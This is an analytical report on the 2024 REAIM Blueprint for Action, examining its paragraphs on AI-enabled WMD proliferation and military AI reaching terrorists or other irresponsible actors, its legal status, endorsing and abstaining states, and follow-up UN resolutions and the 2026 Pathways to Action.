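# The REAIM Blueprint for Action on terrorists, weapons of mass destruction and military AI

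## What the Blueprint says about terrorists and other non-state actors

The REAIM Blueprint for Action is a non-binding international declaration on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits at which governments meet companies, universities and civil society groups to discuss how armed forces should develop and use AI. Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint on 10 September 2024 at the second summit, in Seoul.

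Most of the Blueprint's 20 paragraphs are about armed forces and their own systems, including how to test them, who is responsible for them and how to train the people who operate them. Paragraph 5 covers AI that helps states or non-state actors, including terrorist groups, obtain weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A non-state actor is any person or group that does not act for a government, so the term includes militias and companies as well as terrorists. Paragraph 6 covers the acquisition of military AI by "irresponsible actors".

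### From The Hague to Seoul

The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence organised the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates attended (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), and the governments present agreed a Call to Action, a short statement of principles that more than 50 countries endorsed. Manoj Harjani's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025) describes the summits as a joint Dutch and South Korean initiative. The two governments wanted a broader conversation than the existing one on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

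In the first half of 2024 they held five regional consultations to prepare for Seoul. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) lists them as Singapore in February, Istanbul in May, an online meeting for Europe and North America also in May, and Nairobi and Santiago in June. Afina attended all five for the UN's disarmament research institute. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or harmful uses, was one of the themes that emerged as underexplored. It is directly relevant to paragraphs 5 and 6.

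The Seoul summit took place on 9 and 10 September. South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised it, and the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom co-hosted. According to Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), 1,952 people from 96 countries took part. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that the first plenary session discussed how AI might affect WMD proliferation. Proliferation is the spread of these weapons, or the means to make them, to actors that did not have them.

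### What endorsement means in law

A state that endorses the Blueprint expresses political support but takes on no legal duty. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that works to codify international law, is drafting guidance on documents of this general kind. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) reports that the drafting committee provisionally defines such a document as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee's test is what the participants intended. A statement in the text that it is not legally binding normally settles the matter. Otherwise, a lawyer has to weigh the other signs of intent together, case by case.

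The Blueprint has no such disclaimer, but other evidence indicates that it is not legally binding. Its closing lines invite states to "join" and companies and universities to "support and associate" with it, which is not how states conclude a treaty. It has no provisions on signature, ratification or disputes. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it a "declarative document", and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) calls it a "soft-law document". In views sent to the UN in 2025, South Korea, the summit's host, argued that legally binding instruments on military AI would be premature, which suggests that it did not consider the Blueprint to be one.

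A state does not break international law merely by ignoring paragraph 5, but it may breach other legal obligations in doing so. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) points to UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges states not to support non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against such activity. These obligations bind states whether or not they endorsed the Blueprint, which does not mention the resolution.

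### Paragraph 5: AI as a help towards WMD

Only the first of paragraph 5's three parts mentions terrorists. In it, the endorsers "stress the need to prevent AI technologies from being used" in ways that "contribute to the proliferation" of WMD by states or by "non-state actors including terrorist groups" (REAIM, 2024).

The phrase "AI technologies" is broad. The drafters usually wrote of AI "in the military domain", but they left out that qualifier here, so on a plain reading the clause covers a commercial chatbot or a scientific model as much as an army's software. The omission is not quite conclusive, because paragraph 7 also lacks the qualifier and the whole document is about military AI. But a reading confined to military systems would leave out much of the danger. Palayer and Bruun place the risk that AI gives malicious actors knowledge for making prohibited weapons under civilian AI,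 and they discuss the REAIM summits separately, under military AI. By that division, the first clause of paragraph 5 addresses a civilian AI problem.

"Contribute to" sets a low bar, because an AI could meet it by helping with a single step, without designing a weapon or being part of one. The clause doesn't estimate how much help today's systems give.

"Proliferation" covers the spread of weapons and of the means to make them. If a group already had a chemical agent and used AI only to plan its release, that would be hard to call proliferation, though most people would want a text on terrorism and WMD to cover it. Resolution 1540 covers such a case much more clearly, because its list of activities runs from manufacture and acquisition to transport and use.

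The clause also covers states, which it lists first, so it would apply to a government that used AI to advance a secret nuclear programme. Terrorist groups are included as one example of a non-state actor.

Paragraph 5 treats AI as a possible aid to proliferators, but in its second part the endorsers also emphasise that AI technologies "support and do not hinder" work on non-proliferation, arms control and disarmament. This is worded as a fact but makes better sense as a wish, and the Republic of Korea rephrased it as "should not hinder" in a later submission. The submission also gives examples of how AI could support this work. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, could use AI to sort data and find outliers. Other systems could detect early signs of chemical or biological weapons use, or attempts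 to evade sanctions.

The third part is about governments that already have nuclear weapons. The endorsers say it is "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This covers the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader before a decision, as well as carrying out the order. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that the United States, France and the United Kingdom used the same language in a joint working paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Su and colleagues note that the Blueprint does not specify what "human control and involvement" requires in practice.

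The passage ends with the phrase "without prejudice to the ultimate goal" of a world free of nuclear weapons. This wording presumably lets states that want abolition support human control over nuclear use without appearing to accept the weapons. The passage does not concern terrorists, because they do not make "sovereign decisions".

### Paragraph 6: military AI in the wrong hands

In paragraph 6 the endorsers "underscore the importance of establishing robust control and security measures" to stop "irresponsible actors from acquiring and misusing potentially harmful AI capabilities in the military domain". This paragraph includes the qualifier "in the military domain" and does not mention WMD. The danger it describes is that someone acquires military AI itself, whereas in paragraph 5 the danger is that AI helps someone acquire another weapon.

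The Blueprint does not define "irresponsible actors" or indicate who decides which actors qualify. The term surely covers terrorist groups, but it could also cover a militia, a careless company, or a government that some endorsers distrust. The text would allow one state to endorse paragraph 6 with a jihadist cell in mind while its neighbour endorsed it with the first state in mind.

Later readers have sometimes conflated paragraphs 5 and 6. Su and colleagues describe a single concern, the spread of AI technologies to irresponsible actors, and include under it both states and non-state actors such as terrorist groups. But in their table summarising the Blueprint, the proliferation entry uses paragraph 5's wording on WMD. The Republic of Korea, which hosted the summit, repeated both paragraphs almost word for word in 2025, but in the same document it applied paragraph 6's term to the danger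 in paragraph 5, warning that "irresponsible actors" might use AI to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The Blueprint keeps the two concerns separate, and they call for different remedies.

The Blueprint adds at the end of paragraph 6 that the measures should not get in the way of "equitable access to the benefits" of AI outside the military. Poorer countries raised a similar concern in older disputes over technology controls, objecting that rules against weapons also kept useful civilian goods from them. Controls on AI could have the same effect because hospitals and armies can use the same chips and models.

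The proviso on equitable access applies only to "these measures", meaning those in paragraph 6, which concern military AI. Paragraph 5, which is worded broadly enough to include civilian AI, has no such proviso. A government that restricted civilian models to keep terrorists from getting WMD could cite paragraph 5 and say that the promise of equitable access, read literally, did not apply. The drafters probably did not intend this, but the text does not rule it out.

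### Two cases

Paragraph 5 would cover a terrorist group that used a civilian chatbot to try to get help making a chemical weapon. The chatbot is an AI technology, the group is a non-state actor, and any real help would contribute to proliferation. Paragraph 6 would not cover this case, because the group would have used a product on sale to the public and acquired no military capability. In paragraph 5, the endorsers call for prevention in general terms. In practice that would have to mean something like safeguards in the chatbot, checks on customers, or controls on the materials the group would need next, but the paragraph mentions none of these.

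Now suppose the group obtains software that an army uses to pick out targets in drone footage, and plans to use it with ordinary explosives. Paragraph 6 covers this case if a terrorist group counts as an irresponsible actor, which nobody is likely to dispute. It calls for "control and security measures", which suggests guarding the software against theft, limiting its export and checking who receives it. Paragraph 5 does not apply because no WMD are involved.

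The remedies hardly overlap. An army can secure its targeting software, and a chatbot company can train its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but neither measure addresses the other problem. Some cases would fall under both paragraphs, such as a group stealing a model from a military laboratory and using it to work on a pathogen.

### What the verbs commit anyone to

The Blueprint is written as one very long sentence. It opens by inviting "all stakeholders", from states to universities, to do what its numbered paragraphs list, with verbs such as affirm, recognise, encourage and note. The first verb in paragraph 5 is "stress", and in paragraph 6 it is "underscore". A state that accepts the invitation therefore stresses a need and underscores the importance of something, but does not commit to meeting the need.

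Only paragraphs 10, 16 and 20 begin with "commit". Endorsers commit to further discussions on measures for responsible military AI in paragraph 10, to stronger cooperation on capacity-building (help for countries that lack expertise) in paragraph 16, and to continued dialogue in paragraph 20. These commitments are mild, so the contrast with the other paragraphs is easy to overstate, but they are still promises to do something. Fife reported that the International Law Commission's work is meant for documents that contain commitments, though non-binding ones. Paragraphs 10, 16 and 20 would fit that description more easily than paragraphs 5 or 6.

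Paragraph 10 lists possible measures, including testing protocols, national oversight, continuous monitoring and "enhanced cyber security". Stronger cyber security would help against the theft of military software. None of the listed measures is aimed at WMD or non-state actors, and endorsers commit only to discussing them.

Paragraphs 5 and 6 set no deadline, specify no measures and make no body responsible for acting on them. Harjani, writing for RSIS, found that the Blueprint as a whole lacks guidance on implementation and an institutional structure through which states could commit resources. When South Korea's foreign minister presented the Blueprint, he called it a foundation and said that the next task was "translating principles into concrete actions" (Cho, 2024, *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*).

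### What changed after the 2023 Call to Action

The Call to Action published by REAIM (2023) has 25 numbered points. None of them mentions WMD, nuclear weapons, terrorists or any other non-state actor as a threat. The dangers listed in its preamble are unreliable systems, too little human involvement, unclear liability, unintended consequences and unintended escalation. These are mostly ways a government's own military AI can go wrong. In point 17, the endorsers observed that AI development takes place "primarily in the civil domain" and concluded that companies and universities should join the discussion, but they did not add that outsiders might use civilian tools to cause harm.

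The Blueprint announced in Seoul addresses terrorists and other non-state actors, at least in outline. Paragraph 3 adds "potential misuse or malicious use of the technology" to the list of risks, and paragraphs 5 and 6 follow from it. Joyce Lee's Reuters report, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, lists the wording on WMD and terrorism among the details added that year. In their comparison of military AI initiatives, Su and colleagues also found a measure against proliferation in the Blueprint but none in the Call to Action. The concern was new to REAIM, but China had already raised the proliferation of military AI in a 2021 position paper.

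The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Lee that the summits were now "getting more towards action". He gave as examples risk assessments, human control and confidence-building between states, which all concern how governments handle their own systems. The Pathways to Action, the outcome document of the third summit, in A Coruña (REAIM, 2026), mentions terrorist groups again, but only as people who might tamper with data.

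## The states that endorsed the Blueprint and what they did with its wording

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said 61 states supported the Blueprint. Representatives of more than 90 states had attended the ministerial meeting just before the endorsement, so roughly a third of those states did not endorse it. The ministry's announcement does not name the supporters, and there seems to be no official public list. The names below come from governments' own statements, Reuters and, for two states, a research institute.

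The largest group of endorsers is the European Union (EU), which told the UN in April 2025 that all 27 of its member states had endorsed both the Call to Action and the Blueprint. Its statement appears in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), the Secretary-General's collection of views from 31 states and the EU. Peru, Singapore and Ukraine confirm their endorsements in the same report. Lee reported for Reuters, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, that the United States was among the endorsers. *International Guidelines for Military AI*, a newsletter item that cites Reuters, adds Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom. South Korea belongs on the list as host. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counted Brunei and the Philippines as the only Southeast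 Asian endorsers besides Singapore by January 2025.

That makes 37 states and leaves 24 without a name. Kenya is very probably one of them, since it co-hosted the summit.

The Blueprint's closing lines invite more states to join. Some states joined the Call to Action late. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 endorsers of the Call, without Austria, Hungary, Ireland or Ukraine. By April 2025 the EU counted the first three as endorsers, and Ukraine counted itself as one. There is no sign of similar growth for the Blueprint. In February 2026 RSIS still put its number of endorsers at "more than 60", which is consistent with 61 or a few more.

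The 2024 Blueprint and the 2023 Call to Action have close to the same number of endorsers, but some of the states differ. Malaysia is on the Dutch list for the Call to Action but had not endorsed the Blueprint when RSIS counted in January 2025. China also endorsed only the Call to Action, while Brunei, Peru and the Philippines endorsed only the Blueprint.

### The case the endorsers made

Closing the summit, Foreign Minister Cho described AI as "both an enabler of security and a potential disruptor". He argued that it could make operations more precise and peacekeeping more efficient, but could also cause unintended escalation, fail because of bias, or act in ways its users did not intend. He said governments needed common norms because people's choices would determine which of these happened.

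Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, said he endorsed the Blueprint because it matched the country's existing national and defence policies (Singapore Ministry of Defence, *Dr Ng*, 2024). He admitted that rivalry was the main difficulty, since every government hopes to use AI to get ahead. He thought this made a shared framework both harder to reach and more necessary. He praised the Blueprint for giving armed forces guidelines they could act on and for keeping human decisions "at crisis points".

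Neither minister mentioned terrorists or WMD in the remarks their ministries published. WMD had been on the summit's agenda, but the two hosts presented the Blueprint as a text about how responsible governments should run their own systems.

Outside government, Manoj Harjani of RSIS also argued for the Blueprint. He said that a binding agreement on military AI may not come soon, if at all, and that until then much depends on whether processes like REAIM can establish norms strong enough to deter bad behaviour. That argument is weaker for paragraphs 5 and 6. Norms can put pressure on a government that cares about its reputation, but those paragraphs can affect a group trying to make a nerve agent only indirectly, through what states and companies do to stop it.

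### Resolution 79/239: more states, narrower wording

The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN within weeks of the Seoul summit. They led a resolution that the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, passed in November 2024. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239, titled *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, with 159 states in favour, 2 against and 5 abstaining.

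One clause in the preamble resembles the Blueprint's warning. It lists risks that could follow from military uses of AI, such as an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and "proliferation to non-State actors". The clause does not specify what would proliferate, but the whole sentence is about applying AI in the military domain, so the natural reading is that military AI itself would spread. This is close to the concern in paragraph 6 of the Blueprint, with "non-State actors" in place of "irresponsible actors". The new term is clearer because it excludes rival governments.

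The resolution has no real counterpart to paragraph 5's concern that AI could help someone obtain WMD, and it mentions neither WMD nor terrorist groups. Another preambular clause refers to possible implications for "arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation", which could include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but only where the implications come from military uses of AI. The resolution also "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain", so it leaves out a terrorist group's use of a commercial chatbot, which paragraph 5 covers.

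The preamble records concerns but contains no request to act on them. The nine numbered paragraphs after it encourage states to assess the technology, hold exchanges and help developing countries. They include no request to keep AI away from non-state actors and no mention of REAIM or the Blueprint. The 159 votes are therefore weak evidence that 159 governments shared the Blueprint's worry about terrorists, because those governments were mostly approving further discussion, which is easy to vote for.

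### What endorsers told the Secretary-General in 2025

The Assembly requested a report on states' views and gave governments until 11 April 2025 to reply. Several of them raised weapons of mass destruction again, although the resolution had left the subject out.

South Korea's reply closely followed paragraphs 5 and 6, with some subtle changes. South Korea left out "including terrorist groups" after "non-State actors". It referred to terrorism only once, in a list of AI's benefits, which included helping governments to "combat terrorism". It also changed "AI technologies" to "AI capabilities", the term that the Blueprint normally uses for military systems. It repeated the call for "robust control and security measures" but omitted the proviso on equitable access to civilian AI.

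This omission may not mean much. Terrorist groups are non-state actors whether or not a government names them, and a national submission is not a negotiated text, so the deletion may not have been deliberate. South Korea also went further than the Blueprint by attributing the danger of new chemical and biological weapons to the dual-use nature of AI. Its warning referred to "irresponsible actors with malicious intent", whereas the Blueprint had left "irresponsible actors" undefined. South Korea's wording would exclude a company that was merely careless, at least where weapons are concerned.

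The Netherlands named the dangerous actors more directly. In the United Nations report, it expressed concern that "terrorist organizations, organized crime networks and other non-State actors" were gaining access to military AI, and added that AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier for these groups to produce. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, may be easier for a terrorist group to obtain than a nuclear bomb. The Dutch reply combines two concerns that the Blueprint separates, which suggests that groups would use military AI to make these weapons, although a civilian model could serve them as well or better.

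The United Kingdom, another of the summit's hosts, wrote that the wide availability of advanced AI and other dual-use technologies "likely increases proliferation risks". It expected both state and non-state actors to develop novel weapons as a result. Of the three statements, this one explains most clearly why the danger would grow, but it is the least specific about the weapons and does not mention terrorists.

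Singapore's reply contains nothing on WMD. One of the four principles it adopted for its armed forces in 2021 addresses "malicious actors" by calling for military AI systems that can withstand cyberattacks and attempts to deceive them. Ukraine pointed out that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons with built-in AI. Peru argued that states could set up safeguards against military misuse without hindering AI research in other fields, which is close to the balance sought in paragraph 6.

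Some of the most useful reasoning on WMD came from New Zealand, which has taken part in the REAIM summits but did not mention endorsing the Blueprint. It found it "conceivable" that someone could use AI to develop WMD. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons contain a general-purpose criterion, which prohibits agents according to the purpose for which someone makes or holds them, regardless of the technique used. New Zealand concluded that existing law therefore already prohibits states from using AI to develop such weapons. The Blueprint calls for prevention but does not make a comparable argument or mention either convention.

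The United Nations report's summary of all the replies separates the two dangers that the Dutch had merged. "Several States" worried about AI capabilities spreading to non-state actors, and, under a separate heading, "several States" worried that AI could help such actors obtain WMD, particularly biological weapons. The report gives no number for either group. It also records calls to keep AI technology from non-state actors, followed immediately by a warning against "discriminatory export control". The same dispute lies behind the Blueprint's proviso on equitable access, and it remained unsettled after a year of discussion.

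The Secretary-General added his own warning about chemical and biological weapons and recommended that states create a dedicated process on military AI. Singapore had already told him it would favour an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join. The Netherlands and South Korea then sponsored a second resolution, 80/58, which the Assembly adopted later in 2025. It called for a more modest three-day informal exchange in Geneva, due in June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) described recent UN discussions at the end of July as a new forum for the subject.

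### The Pathways to Action

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, between the second UN resolution and the Geneva meeting. Its outcome document, the Pathways to Action, has 28 paragraphs. In the seventh, the endorsers build on the Call to Action and the Blueprint and say they are "convinced that the time has come" to put the principles in both into operation. A reader might expect the recommendations that follow to explain how to apply paragraphs 5 and 6 of the Blueprint in practice, for example by offering a way to check who receives a military model.

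The Pathways document published by REAIM does not mention WMD, nuclear weapons or "irresponsible actors". Its opening list of risks also leaves out malicious use, which the Blueprint had included among the risks of AI. The risks it lists are miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation, all of which can happen without anyone meaning harm.

The Blueprint mentions terrorist groups once, in paragraph 17, where the endorsers invite states and others to strengthen the protection of data against "compromise, poisoning or other manipulation, also by non-state actors, including terrorist groups". Data poisoning means corrupting the examples an AI system learns from so that it later makes mistakes. For example, if someone slipped mislabelled images into the training data for a system that recognises vehicles, the system might mistake an ambulance for an armoured car.

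The phrase about terrorist groups in the Pathways is almost the same as in paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, but the danger is that a group sabotages somebody else's AI system, rather than that it uses AI to get a weapon. The Pathways overlap slightly with paragraph 6 because they also call for protecting the confidentiality of data, and stolen military data could help a group build its own system. The remedy is more concrete than anything in paragraphs 5 or 6, since an army can audit its data and restrict who may alter it, but it would do nothing about a group that uses a commercial model to work on a pathogen.

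The document gives no reason for leaving out WMD. Data poisoning was already a common worry among the endorsers. South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom had all raised it in their 2025 replies to the UN. Spain, which hosted the 2026 summit, listed data poisoning among the main risks and did not mention WMD. These replies resemble paragraph 17 but do not show how it came about.

The Pathways also lack the Blueprint's wording on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu find this unsurprising, because states with nuclear weapons would not want conditions on how they deploy them. They cite as evidence a separate 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state either opposed or declined to support.

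This explanation is plausible for a binding commitment, of the kind recommended by a commission of experts that the Dutch government set up. It is less convincing for a non-binding sentence, since the United States, the United Kingdom and France all accepted one in Seoul. It also concerns how governments control their own arsenals, and cannot simply be applied to the first part of paragraph 5, because a nuclear-armed state has good reason to want terrorists kept away from such weapons.

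The endorsers did not withdraw anything. They refer to the Blueprint as a foundation, and in paragraph 26 of the Pathways they are asked to make the Blueprint's principles better known to their industries. The 2024 endorsements of paragraphs 5 and 6 still stand, but the third summit made no recommendations on how to carry those paragraphs out.

### Fewer endorsers in 2026

Thirty-five states had endorsed the Pathways when the summit closed on 5 February. By 26 February, RSIS counted 40 of the 85 that had attended. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), a later list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that was online by July, has 45 names. Unlike South Korea in 2024, Spain named every endorser, so readers can check which of the 37 known endorsers of the Blueprint are on the list.

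Of the 37 states known to have endorsed the Blueprint, 29 are also on Spain's list of states that endorsed its successor. The eight missing are Brunei, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Peru, Poland, Slovakia and the United States. The absence of five EU members is surprising, because in April 2025 the EU called the REAIM documents "highly important" and stressed its members' unanimous support. The other 16 states on Spain's list include Canada, Ghana, Kenya, Norway, Pakistan and Turkey. Some of them probably endorsed the Blueprint too, so the overlap is probably larger than 29. But Spain's list has only 45 names, so at least 16 of the Blueprint's 61 endorsers had not endorsed its successor.

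Harjani and Liu suggest several causes for the lower support. The summit took place months later than planned and had lost some momentum by then. The United States' relations with China had worsened, as had its relations with Europe, partly over Greenland. They reject the idea that the UN process had drawn states away from REAIM, because the same two governments had started both. That argument is only partly convincing, since a state could still decide that one forum was enough.

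None of these causes is related to terrorists or WMD. The document open for endorsement in A Coruña in 2026 omitted the Blueprint's warning, so the endorsement figures cannot show whether governments cared less about that warning than they had in 2024.

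## The states that stayed out and their reasons

About 30 governments, including China's, sent representatives to Seoul but did not endorse the Blueprint. Russia, which was not at the summit, did not endorse it either. The United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 but declined the Pathways to Action in 2026. Press reports have sometimes treated these cases as the same.

### Who did not endorse in 2024

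The Japan Times (2024) reported that over a third of the participating countries refused to back the text, but it wrongly listed Russia among them, alongside China and Israel. The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) reported that Russia was not invited, for the second summit running, amid condemnation of its invasion of Ukraine. Fortune (2024) and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) gave the same explanation. Russia's 2025 complaint to the UN about a "narrow forum" that lacked major developers of AI weapons, including Russia, is consistent with this. Russia would probably have refused to back the Blueprint if it had been invited.

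India and Israel attended the Seoul summit but chose not to sign the Blueprint, according to Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). This is hard to confirm without an official list of the Blueprint's endorsers, but other evidence is consistent with it. Neither state is on the list published by the Government of the Netherlands in 2023 or the one published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2026. In its 2025 reply to the UN, Israel said it had endorsed a separate text led by the United States, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The reply did not mention the Blueprint, which Israel probably would have cited too if it had endorsed it.

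Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, although it shares several of the objectors' complaints. Daum News, citing the foreign ministry in Seoul, listed Pakistan and Switzerland among the 61 supporters, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada names Canada as another. These three states bring the number of endorsers known by name from 37 to 40, and all three later endorsed the Pathways.

India's recorded positions suggest two reasons for staying out, though India was not commenting on the Seoul summit in either case. India told the UN that any regulation should cover "applications and use", not the technology itself, whereas paragraph 5 of the Blueprint is about "AI technologies" in general. India also rejects obligations under human rights law in armed conflict (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanations of Vote*, 2025), while paragraph 7 includes human rights law, "as applicable",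 in the law that AI applications must follow. Israel's reply gives less indication of its reasons. Israel asked for a "pragmatic, balanced and incremental approach" and did not criticise the REAIM summits.

### China

The day after the summit closed, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about it. Mao said that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and had set out its principles there, which include developing AI for good and upholding multilateralism (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). She did not mention the Blueprint. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, complained that foreign media had "hyped" China's decision not to back it.

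Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* names the clause on human control over nuclear weapons as China's main objection. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suspects that China wanted no limits on its military AI while American chip restrictions were already slowing it down. Neither attributes its explanation to a Chinese official.

The nuclear explanation is plausible, because China would have accepted a formula written by three rivals if it had endorsed the Blueprint. The clause repeats the joint American, British and French wording of 2022, and Japan called on the other nuclear-weapon states "to follow suit" in its reply to the UN.

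In 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United Nations recorded nine votes against it, including those of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. RSIS reported that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. This makes it harder to believe that China was unusually hostile to human control as such, although the resolution covered more than the Blueprint's clause does and the vote doesn't show what China thought in Seoul.

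China's best argument for staying out comes from its 2025 reply to the United Nations. China asked all countries, "especially the major Powers", not to seek absolute military superiority through AI, and called for governance based on universal participation and broad consensus. On this view, the main danger is a dominant power using AI to extend its lead. The Blueprint mentions the risk of an arms race but asks no state to give up seeking an advantage, so China could fairly say that the text does not address the problem China cares about most.

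The demand for universal participation is a weaker explanation for China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint. China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, at a summit with the same organisers and without Russia, so the forum alone cannot have been the obstacle a year later.

China also told the UN that states should "reduce proliferation risks" without hindering innovation and peaceful uses, and presented this as one of the proposals behind its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Paragraph 6 of the Blueprint is meant to strike much the same balance. China's reply does not specify who might acquire the technology and mentions neither terrorists nor non-state actors.

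### Russia

Russia argued in its reply to the UN that existing international law already applies fully to AI weapons and that there are "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions. It said that agreeing norms for "responsible" use would be premature because, in its view, Western countries promote this concept and international law does not recognise it. It described the REAIM summits as "divisive" and said their outcome documents could not serve as a basis for further work.

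Russia's legal objection is reasonable. A court can test conduct against a treaty, but states have not agreed what "responsible" requires, and the Blueprint does not define "irresponsible actors" either. Russia's objection about participation is weaker. It wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of UN members were missing from such forums, but nearly half of the UN's 193 members had government representatives in Seoul.

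In the same reply, Russia listed ways to reduce the risks of AI weapons, including "maximum protection against unauthorized access" and keeping the weapons away from non-state actors, who might use them illegally. These measures are very close to paragraph 6, but Russia was more specific about when they apply, writing that states could use them at every stage from development to disposal.

In November 2024 Russia voted against the Dutch and South Korean resolution whose preamble warns of "proliferation to non-State actors". The committee vote was 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea cast the other vote against. But in April 2025 Russia opened its reply by welcoming the resolution's adoption, and then repeated the warning in its own words. It evidently objected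 to something else in the text, or to the states behind it.

### The UN as the proper forum

Egypt made the fullest case for moving the subject to the UN. Egypt is on neither the Dutch list for 2023 nor the Spanish list for 2026, and its position in 2024 is unconfirmed. In its 2025 reply, it warned that separate initiatives, with different priorities and perceptions of threat, could leave states with a fragmented policy framework or competing processes. It wanted a "universal, independent, single-track and trusted platform" under the UN.

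There is a good argument for this position. Most states did not endorse the Blueprint, and some took no part in the summit. If its principles later became the standard for every army, those states would be judged by rules they had not helped to write.

The states that want the UN in charge disagree about which part of it should lead. Russia prefers the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. Egypt replied in effect that this group is not universal, has too narrow a mandate and has made minimal progress. Pakistan proposed dividing the work among several UN bodies. It wanted the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, to deal with the strategic dangers, and had suggested a new agenda item there in 2023.

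Pakistan also acknowledged the value of initiatives outside the UN, provided that states do not pursue them in isolation. It endorsed both the Blueprint and the Pathways, so a government can evidently want the UN at the centre and still support a REAIM text. Paragraph 19 of the Blueprint, as printed in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), is compatible with that position. It acknowledges the expert group, the Conference on Disarmament and the UN Disarmament Commission, and describes the various initiatives as ideally "synergistic and complementary".

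The Netherlands and South Korea met part of the objection with their 2024 General Assembly resolution, which Egypt called "an important step". Doing so meant leaving out the warning in paragraph 5 of the Blueprint.

The choice of forum also matters for paragraph 5 because the danger it describes comes largely from civilian products, and companies and universities take part in REAIM summits alongside governments. Egypt would let such groups contribute to a UN process, provided that states kept their sovereign right to make policy. Iran went further and called it "vital" that regulatory authority remain with states. A treaty would need that arrangement, but the people who build a commercial chatbot have to be involved early in work on its safeguards.

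### Export controls and equal access

Egypt accepts the danger that the Blueprint describes in paragraph 6, and listed "misuse and proliferation by non-State actors" among the risks of AI. But it wanted any response to preserve "the rights of States to acquire AI and dual-use technologies", and it opposed "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms" and "discriminatory export controls".

Indonesia, which had not endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025, took a similar position. It named proliferation to non-state actors and "irresponsible misuse" as risks, and asked that governance frameworks not impose conditions or barriers that restrict developing countries' access.

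The dispute is older than military AI. Pakistan and China raised it at the committee meeting that approved the 2024 resolution, though neither was speaking about the Blueprint. Pakistan said that political exceptions had undermined the credibility of export control regimes. China said that although these controls are often defended as affecting less than 1 per cent of world trade, that share can consist of the cutting-edge equipment that poorer countries need to catch up.

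The votes that day showed that states were more divided over access to technology than over military AI. Only two states opposed the military AI resolution, while a text on promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses passed by 102 to 53, with 25 abstentions. Both texts covered many subjects, so the votes are only a rough guide to states' views on either issue.

The Blueprint addresses this concern through the proviso on equitable access in paragraph 6. Chile evidently found the proviso satisfactory, since its government repeated it almost exactly in its own reply. It would not satisfy Egypt, for several reasons.

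The proviso protects only non-military uses, but Egypt claimed a right to acquire dual-use technologies and also wanted developing countries to benefit from AI's military applications. If a government wanted advanced chips for its hospitals and its army, a supplier could refuse the whole order because of the army without clearly violating the proviso.

It also protects access to "the benefits" of AI, which need not mean access to the technology. A supplier could deny a country the chips to train its own models, sell it a finished medical service, and argue that the country was still getting the benefits. China and Indonesia both want developing countries to build their own capabilities, so such an arrangement would address only part of their concern.

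Finally, the proviso contains no procedure, a gap that Egypt's word "arbitrary" describes well. A state that loses access because a supplier considers it irresponsible has nowhere to appeal.

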